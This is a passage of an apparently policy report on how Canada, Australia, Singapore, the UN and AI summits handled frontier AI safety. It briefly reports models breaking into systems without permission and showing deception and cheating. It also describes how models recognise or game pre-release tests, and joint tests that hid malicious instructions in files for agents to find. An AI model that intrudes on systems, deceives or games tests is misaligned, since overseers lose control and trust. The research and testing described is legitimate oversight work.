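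The amendments could strengthen or weaken the law. Covering agents would make it more relevant to the 2026 incidents, in which models broke into systems without permission. But a government that wants its country to be among the top three in AI also has a reason to narrow the duties before they cost its own companies anything.

The two safety institutes have begun to work together more closely, although their governments' laws have little in common. They held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with about 30 people, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean side presented its research on policy and model evaluation, and its work on *multimodal red-teaming*, in which testers use images or sound as well as text to make a model misbehave.

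South Korea's grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and we can't know before it ends whether the ministry will investigate anyone. Japan has set no comparable date.

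## What did Canada and Australia drop, and what did they keep?

Canada and Australia gave up their planned AI laws, while Japan and South Korea passed AI laws after the Seoul summit. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, and the next government chose not to revive it. Australia abandoned its proposed rules in December 2025, a week after it announced a safety institute. Both countries now test advanced models without a law requiring developers to cooperate. Since September 2026, Canada has been asking other governments to set up an international board to test models before release.

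### Canada's bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was one part of Bill C-27, a privacy bill that the Canadian government tabled in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, describes its aim of a comprehensive framework as ambitious. The Act dealt with AI in commercial activity, and most of its duties fell on whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system. That company would have had to:

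1. work out whether its system was high-impact, using criteria that the government would write later;
2. identify and reduce the risks of harm and of biased results;
3. check that these measures worked, and keep records;
4. publish a plain-language description of the system;
5. tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could have demanded records and ordered an audit. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using or offering it. Breaking the rules could have cost a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to C$25 million or 5 per cent for a company that knowingly or recklessly released a system likely to cause serious harm, if that harm occurred.

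Canada's bill had a version of the powers over incident reporting and halting a dangerous model that British MPs in 2026 found missing in the UK.

But the bill was not written with frontier models in mind. The original text had no compute threshold and no separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have named seven classes of high-impact use and set separate duties for general-purpose systems. Parliament never adopted them.

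The bill was also unpopular. McInnes Cooper (2025), a Canadian law firm, recalls that many people were surprised to find AI rules inside a privacy bill, and objected that the government had not properly consulted industry or civil society. Others disliked that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also regulate it.

A Commons committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and killed every bill that had not passed, including one on online harms (Fasken, 2025).

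The Canadian bill died two weeks before Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty, so the US retreat did not kill it. The retreat may have helped prevent the bill's revival.

### Why Carney did not revive it

Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and that May appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon said the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, he added that it was hard for Canada to regulate alone because neither the United States nor China wanted to accept limits on AI.

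Solomon's reference to the American position is fairly good evidence of American influence. But he was describing a problem that any middle-sized country faces, and the bill he inherited had little support. The Carney government did openly give way to Washington on another technology policy in June 2025, when it cancelled a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The AI bill had lapsed almost six months earlier, so there was no bill left for Washington to oppose.

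The government published its replacement policy on 4 June 2026. The policy includes more than C$2 billion of spending, some of it announced earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Its main target is for 60 per cent of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent.

*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust its "north star", because people who distrust AI will not use it. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems in one survey the strategy cites, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Ministers still chose to rely on privacy and online safety laws, and on more money for the safety institute, rather than propose a law on the most dangerous models.

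In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026) accepts that dropping a European-style AI Act was justifiable, since other countries had not taken up the model and the EU had struggled to carry it out. He finds the lack of transparency rules harder to understand. The strategy does not require companies to disclose which works they trained their models on, and its certification scheme for trusted AI is voluntary. He also argues that more money for the institute cannot solve problems such as automated hiring or police use of AI.

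Two bills followed within days. Bill C-34, tabled on 10 June, would require operators of AI chatbots and social media to protect children, and would force social media platforms to block under-16s. Chatbots that imitate human relationships would need emergency measures and safeguards against impersonation and emotional dependence, according to Gowling WLG. A privacy bill tabled on 15 June would require organisations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people, CFJC Today reported. One new commission would enforce both bills.

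These duties mostly concern how a chatbot affects its user. They would do little about a model that breaks into a network or helps somebody build a weapon.

They are also a long way off. According to the law firm Torys (2026), cabinet must name a responsible minister, appoint the members and a chair, and set up a head office before the commission can exist. Every regulation then needs a public comment period. Osman (2026) reported in The Logic that many of the measures would not be enforceable for years. In November Solomon still described the legislation as something he had tabled.

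The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill by pointing out that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harms. That argument applies at least as well to frontier developers, whose models change faster than social media platforms do, but Canada still depends on voluntary action to address frontier risk. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* discusses two cases in which American companies alone made the safety decisions and no Canadian regulator could scrutinise them.

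### Carney's technology stability board

Canada's tone changed in September 2026, when a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and several chief executives called for slower development. Carney told Bloomberg that a global "technology stability board" would make sense. Solomon raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December he was still pressing for the board and said something needed to be set up very quickly, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

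Carney's model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could agree on standards and watch for threats to the financial system. The board cannot make law, but its standards matter because each member has a regulator at home that can impose them on banks.

The weak point in Carney's idea is that Canada has no authority that could impose a standard on an AI developer, and neither do most of the other countries covered here. A technology board without such authorities behind it would be closer to the existing network of safety institutes than to the Financial Stability Board. Canada could fix its part of the problem by giving its institute legal powers, but it has not proposed to.

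The board is nevertheless a clear break with Washington. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), Canada backed the heads of the two companies in June when they proposed an American-led coalition on AI rules at a G7 lunch. Nothing binding came of it. Three months later, Carney proposed a body that the United States would not necessarily lead.

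Solomon has become a little franker too. At a Montreal conference in September, he avoided a question about whether AI posed an existential risk, saying "we take all the risks seriously", according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). In Vancouver on 10 November, he called loss of control "a real concern" and described it as a system that people expect to do one thing but that "goes rogue and does something else". Jäger's *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (2026) reports that he also said the solution was to "build better AI".

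The government has put money behind that belief. Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit set up by Yoshua Bengio, who wants to build AI designed so that it cannot go rogue. That is about three times the total Ottawa has promised its own safety institute. The research could be very valuable, but it doesn't restrain other developers' models in the meantime.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, Canada's leading AI developer, is wary of the alarm over frontier AI. He criticised Anthropic for asking Washington to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety, and warned of a few Silicon Valley firms "trying to pull up the ladder behind them". He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Canadian government will listen to him because Cohere is the country's only frontier developer.

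### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's plan got less far than Canada's but would have covered frontier models more directly. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a consultation paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, together with a voluntary standard that companies could adopt straight away. Developers and users of high-risk systems would have had to:

1. assign responsibility for compliance and publish how they do it;
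2. set up a process for managing risk;
3. protect their systems and control the quality of their data;
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. keep people able to control a system or step in;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or produces what they are looking at;
7. give people a way to challenge the results;
8. share information with other companies along the supply chain;
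9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. have somebody assess whether they comply, and certify it.

The paper proposed two categories of high-risk AI. The first was risky uses, such as screening job applicants. The second was all advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses. The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties only to models with systemic risk, so Australia's proposal could have put testing duties on more developers.

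The mandatory guardrails were only a proposal. Husic had not chosen between amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would adapt them all, and passing a single AI Act. The law firm Piper Alderman nevertheless describes the guardrails as a government promise.

### Why Australia dropped them

The best argument against the guardrails came from the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser. Its interim report of August 2025 estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and reasoned roughly as follows:

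- Most harms from AI, such as fraud or discrimination, are old harms that existing laws already forbid.
- Regulators should therefore review those laws for gaps before Parliament adds new ones.
- Where they find a gap, a change that applies to all technologies is usually better than a rule for AI alone.
- Rules specific to AI should be a last resort, so the government should pause the guardrails until the reviews finish.

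Business groups made a similar argument and added that stricter rules than those in larger markets would put off investors. Husic, who had lost his ministerial post after the May 2025 election, disagreed and called for an AI Act.

The Commission's reasoning is persuasive about risky uses, since an employer who discriminates with software breaks the same law as one who discriminates without it. It is much less persuasive about dangerous capabilities. Each regulator will find gaps in its own field, but Australia, like Britain, has no regulator responsible for a model that can plan a cyberattack. Laws like those against discrimination also tend to work after somebody has been hurt, which is too late for the harms that worried ministers at Bletchley and Seoul.

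The government sided with the Commission. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 set the guardrails aside and relied on existing law, which it promised to strengthen and clarify. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* lists the plan's three goals, in order, as capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe, and calls the approach "light touch". IAPP described the plan as a turn to investment after a "more safety-oriented strategy".

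Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, call this a "major reversal". Ministers also dropped a permanent advisory board of outside experts, although the 2024 budget had set aside A$21.6 million to establish it and reshape the National AI Centre (Startup Daily, *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan*, 2025). That left the new institute as almost all of the government's response to advanced AI. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) wrote in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the safety plan amounted to little more than a single bullet point and that the institute was still recruiting.

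Australian ministers changed course after Trump did, so they may have been following Washington, but they publicly justified the change by citing productivity and existing law. There is no Australian equivalent of the Labour sources who linked Britain's delay to Trump, or of Solomon's remark about the United States and China. Australia also founded its institute ten months into the American retreat, even though it had not committed to one when the network first met in San Francisco. It would have been unlikely to do so if it were simply copying Trump.

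### Two small institutes

| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2024 | 25 November 2025 |
| Money | C$50 million over five years, then another C$50 million in 2026 | A$30 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Agreements with developers | Memorandum with Cohere | Memorandums with frontier laboratories |
| Main activity | Funding and directing research | Testing, and technical advice to regulators |

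Neither Canada's nor Australia's institute has much money. Canada's first grant was C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Britain's institute was spending in 2024.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute studies risks from systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight", so loss of control is within its remit. It mostly funds outside research. One stream of money goes through CIFAR, a research charity, which announced ten small projects in June 2025. The other goes to the National Research Council for projects that the government chooses. *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, reports 13 of these, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. The institute also signed a C$1 million research partnership with its British counterpart in July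 2025.

Australia's institute took longer to start work. Kate Conroy became general manager in May 2026, and the same month the UK AI Security Institute announced an agreement to share research findings and work with the Australians on testing methods. By the middle of the year Conroy's staff had begun testing models, according to AAP, the Australian news agency. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, was by then warning that frontier models showed "early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness". His language was stronger than the December plan's priorities would suggest, but the government promised only to investigate these risks, not to restore a duty on developers to test for them.

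### Testing without a law

Canada's part in an international test published in February 2025 shows what an institute can do without legal powers. The test examined whether models follow their safety rules equally well in different languages. Researchers translated thousands of prompts into ten languages, with Canada contributing the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu parts. The prompts covered crime, privacy and attempts to get round safeguards, all of which a model ought to refuse or handle carefully. The researchers ran them through two models and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. Safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied by language.

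That work is useful for a country with large immigrant communities, and a company that tests only in English would miss the problem. The weights of both models were already public, so the testers did not need permission, but their results came too late to affect the models' release.

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a harder test that Australia took part in in July 2025. It examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The Australian contributors included Data61, part of the national science agency, and the Gradient Institute, a non-profit. The main aim was to find out how to test agents, which was sensible because agents can take many routes to the same result and are harder to score than a single answer. The test took place four months before Australia announced its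 institute, so the country could already do joint testing of this kind without one.

The institute adds a permanent staff and a link to regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the institute will give technical information to agencies dealing with harm from AI. I think this is the strongest defence of the Australian approach, because an institute with no powers can still help a consumer or privacy regulator that has them.

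The link does not help with unreleased models, for which both institutes depend on the developer's goodwill. A memorandum of understanding is normally a statement of intent, so a company can back out without penalty. The institutes also depend on the US government, whose export order against Anthropic in June 2026 cut off Canadians and Australians like everyone else.

When an OpenAI model got into the Australian health statistics service that same month, Australia's safety institute had no legal right to examine the model or see OpenAI's records of what the model had done.

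## Who kept international AI safety research going?

Most governments outside the EU cannot force developers to let them test unreleased models, so they depend heavily on joint international research. Since January 2025, Singapore, Britain and the United Nations have done the most to organise it. The US government has withdrawn from some of this work, though American companies and scientists still take part. The research has influenced a few laws and testing methods, but there is no public sign that it has made any developer hold back a model.

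### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, Singapore's government held the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, according to the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They included Americans and Chinese, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the document, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

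The Consensus is a list of research problems and contains no promises. The researchers sorted the problems into three areas:

1. *Risk assessment* means working out how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes tests of what a model can do, and ways for outsiders to check a developer's own tests.
2. *Development* means building a trustworthy system. Engineers state how it should behave, design it to behave that way and verify that it does.
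3. *Control* means monitoring a system once it is in use and stepping in when it misbehaves.

The idea is that each stage catches some of the failures that the one before it missed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) explains why rivals might work on such a list together. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety, and an AI disaster anywhere could likewise turn the public against every developer. The argument works well for tests of dangerous abilities, which bring a company little commercial advantage. It is weaker for techniques that also make a model more reliable, since customers pay for reliability.

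Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. They added a fourth area, *societal resilience*, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This area covers work such as patching software faster, reporting incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The 2026 text also warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years". It calls on researchers to define clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control, and to find tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It also raises the concern that developers now use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to check.

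Chinese scientists helped to write this text. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for Chinese organisations, and two of them, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, also back China's own AI safety association. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The text does not bind the contributors' employers or governments, and is presented as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document".

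Officials from Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India are among the contributors. Nobody on the list represents the US government.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. *Least privilege*, for example, means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task, and *interruptibility* means people can stop it. According to the report, practices are least settled where several agents work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

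### Why a small state could host both sides

Singapore has no frontier developer, so neither the United States nor China has to fear that the host will use the meeting to help a domestic company. It has close defence ties with the United States and trades heavily with China. It belongs to the network of safety institutes, which China has never joined, but is not a named founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

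The design of the meeting probably mattered more. Singapore invited researchers instead of asking governments to sign a declaration, and kept AI policy out of scope. China had declined to sign the ministers' statement at Seoul and the United States had declined to sign in Paris, but scientists can endorse a list of research problems without committing their governments to anything. For the same reason, the Consensus cannot oblige either country to do the research.

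Singapore gains from this too. Its technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, described cooperation as a way to "optimise limited resources" (IMDA, 2026). A small country cannot test every model that its companies use. IMDA (2026) also argues that doubts about the reliability of agents are holding back their adoption, and the government wants businesses to use them.

### Three joint tests

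The network of safety institutes has done more practical work. Its members have run three joint tests, and the US played a smaller role each time.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several, all anonymous |
| Main question | Do three institutes get the same result? | Do safeguards and automated grading work equally well in ten languages? | How should testers examine AI agents? |
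| American part | Joint leader | Helped to analyse results | Not among the named participants |

In the first test, three institutes gave one model the same school maths problems. Britain scored it at 94.8 per cent, the United States at 96.4 and Singapore at 89.9. The teams shared their code and found that the gap came from how their software read the answers and how much text the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

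A second gap was harder to remove. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American score was 82.7 and the British score was 73.3, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. If countries set legal thresholds but tested in their own ways, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another.

The second test, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris during the summit, added a cybersecurity exercise with 130,000 samples. All participants used the same British testing software, which saved the time the first group had spent reconciling results. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), came out that June and does not list the United States among the participants.

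The third test was the largest. Its main part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, worked as follows:

1. The institutes wrote or adapted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and about 1,200 simulated tools, such as a program for reading files.
2. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but hid a malicious instruction in a file, or were vague enough for a careless agent to send private data to the wrong person.
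3. Two models attempted the tasks as agents. Two others then judged each agent's reasoning and actions as well as its final answer.
4. People who spoke each language judged the same records.

The better of the two agents passed at most about 57 per cent of tasks in any language, and the other at most about 35 per cent. In earlier tests of ordinary conversation, pass rates had reached about 99 per cent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

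The pass rate in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures competence as well as safety, so those figures do not mean that agents misbehaved in half of all cases. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the vague tasks, if it could not work the tools. The more useful finding is that the judges disagreed with people on roughly a quarter of the tasks and were too lenient in most languages. A company that relies on one AI system to check another would therefore miss some unsafe behaviour.

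The British, Australian and EU institutes also tested how well two open models could hack. Doubling the amount of text a model could process brought almost no extra successes. Bugs in the test computers appeared in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, which is worrying because such bugs can make a dangerous model look harmless.

None of the three exercises tested an unreleased model, and none examined help with biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. The organisers said throughout that they were studying methods, not judging products. Some members have since continued working in pairs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents can do everyday work without leaking data.

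### What the new name changed

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had chaired when it began. All ten founding members stayed, including the United States.

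The change fits an American pattern, since the US government had renamed its own institute six months earlier. In May 2026 NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a new focus on innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). No member has said that it dropped the word "safety" to keep the United States in, but that is a likely reason, and a defensible one if the change preserved access to American expertise.

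The daily work changed little, since the joint tests had been about methods from the start, but the stated purpose became narrower. In 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had set out to explain the risks of advanced systems and "suggest solutions". After San Diego its members listed principles of good testing, such as having a clear objective, publishing methods and estimating uncertainty. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open whether a test should begin with a *risk model*, a theory of how the thing being measured could cause real-world harm. At Seoul, ministers had wanted thresholds for severe risk, and setting one requires such a theory.

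The network finished its first guidance document in the summer of 2026, when members met in Seoul. It covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to show its full ability. The document builds mainly on a publication by NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Although the United States no longer leads the network, its technical work still shapes the network's recommendations.

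Other members are working on the questions left open in San Diego. Canada's institute argued that institutes should be open about their methods but withhold test material on weapons and hacking, because it could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. France's institute advised institutes with little money to ask first which decision a test would inform. The members plan to agree on guidance on AI agents next.

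### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, and its second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an expert to its advisory panel. The countries included China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Britain, France and Germany, but not the United States.

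Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The commerce department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not explain why, so it is unclear whether Washington disliked the content or wanted fewer international commitments. The report's content had changed less than the politics around it. In the same month, as Brookings noted, the United States signed the New Delhi summit declaration, so it was not refusing every joint text on AI.

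The US government's absence did little practical damage to the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts, and many of the report's writers and senior advisers work at American universities. Britain's AI Security Institute provided much of the secretariat.

The other governments' contributions were also modest. Their nominated experts gave only technical feedback, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Nominating an expert requires little commitment from a state, so a long list of countries is poor evidence that they will act on the findings.

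The report's scope is better evidence against a general retreat. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio's team cut these and concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The report warns that tests before release have become less reliable because models more often recognise them or exploit loopholes in them. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

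A yearly report can also fall behind new AI models. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the second edition came out, and within weeks the 2026 Singapore meeting was discussing abilities the report could not have covered.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all the UN's regions. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a political forum where governments discuss the panel's findings.

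The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covers far more than frontier risk, including jobs, democracy, culture and children. According to the report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which explains why many countries want a forum of this kind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, but Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

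The dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, with all 193 UN members invited. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups, such as companies and civil society, ranked safety first. Only governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first. For many governments, the urgent problem is having too little AI, which China has addressed more directly than the safety institutes have.

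The United States sent a White House adviser to the meeting, but nobody of high rank. The adviser spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term.

Smaller states did much of the work around these bodies. Switzerland hosted the dialogue and co-convened the AI for Good summit, which a UN agency held in Geneva the same week. Geneva will also host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast. At AI for Good, a Chinese state institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests of AI models. China is not a member of the network of institutes, so a UN meeting in a neutral country was a natural place to make the offer.

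Kenya has been the only African member of that network since it began. Its team wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the third joint test, on scams such as impersonation, and helped to translate the tasks into Kiswahili and check the results. Most of the other tasks came from existing public collections. Kenya also helped to analyse the hacking tests. Its contribution was small in numbers, but testers in London or Singapore would probably have missed some failures that a Kiswahili speaker can see.

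### Does any of this change what companies and large states do?

The clearest effects are in the law. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July 2026, whom Tanner and colleagues do not name, said that California's incident-reporting rules draw partly on the *International AI Safety Report* and that the report's three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. China has no general AI law, so they presumably meant its narrower rules or its guidance. Borrowed categories are a weak form of influence, but they make it easier for countries to compare incidents later.

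The network's guidance may matter most in Europe, where the EU code normally calls for independent evaluators and the AI Office can enforce the law behind the code. Those evaluators will need an accepted method. The guidance is voluntary, but it could gain some legal weight if the AI Office expects evaluators to follow it, which the office has not yet said it will do.

Company staff attend meetings in Singapore and comment on drafts, but the companies have accepted no duties and can ignore the conclusions. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Parliaments, unlike researchers, can provide both, but most have chosen not to.

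The agreement among the three international documents is also less independent than it appears. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on Singapore's steering committee. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley advised on the *International AI Safety Report* and helped to steer the Consensus. These texts agree partly because the same people wrote or reviewed them, so a government that doubts one is unlikely to be persuaded by the others.

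The work has had the least effect on the United States and China. The AI dialogue they agreed in September 2026 came out of talks between finance and trade officials, and there is no public evidence that the Singapore meetings prompted it. Participants at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

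But if the two governments do negotiate seriously, they will have to define loss of control and decide which incidents to report. American and Chinese scientists have already worked on both problems together in Singapore, and at least one of them, Xue Lan, advises China's State Council. These scientists could give the negotiators a shared technical starting point that neither government built.

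## Did the language of summits and national strategies change everywhere?

Almost every government that signs AI summit declarations accepted weaker language on severe harm after 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, and 26 of them endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 that does not contain the word "risk". The wording began to soften in Seoul in May 2024, while Joe Biden was still president.

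National documents changed in several directions, and some became more frank during 2026. Declarations are also easy to sign, and several governments signed mild ones while enforcing or proposing much stricter rules of their own.

### Who signed

| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |
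| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Paris list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lacks six of the Bletchley countries: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. The list attached to the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi lacks only two Bletchley countries, Nigeria and Türkiye. It includes both Iran and Israel, and both Russia and Ukraine. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsers.

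Each host chose its own theme and guest list. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion of investment. A statement for that many governments was likely to be vaguer than one for 30, whoever was US president.

### The two refusals in Paris

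The Paris statement lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without concentrated markets; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and coordinated international governance. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, set up with the International Energy Agency.

On frontier AI, the signatories of the Paris summit statement did little more than praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the companies' voluntary commitments. The only risks they named were those to "information integrity", such as false or manipulated content. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the plan.

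The signatories reaffirmed a promise to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations, and the General Assembly created both later in 2025.

According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". None of the reported objections concerned frontier risk, and the statement had hardly any frontier language left to refuse. The American refusal is therefore better evidence of hostility to international AI policy in general than of a retreat from frontier safety.

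Britain gave different reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Donald Trump, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". These statements come from the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

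Ministers kept to that explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament that March, Clark (2025) said that Britain had worked hard for a text that balanced opportunity with security. Twycross (2025) repeated the spokesperson's reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

The complaint about security was accurate, since the Paris statement never mentions national security. People who wanted stronger safety policy also thought the text lacked substance. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify what the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign and hoped it would still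 allow close work with American partners.

A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention national security or global governance either. If Britain had refused in Paris for the reasons it gave, it should have refused again. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi text, so Britain made the same choice as Washington both times. Two cases are too few to prove much, and Britain may simply have decided that a non-binding text wasn't worth another argument, but following Washington explains its choices better than its official reasons do.

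### New Delhi

India hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes: skills, access for social purposes, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth.

In the passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They welcome a shared online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape human control.

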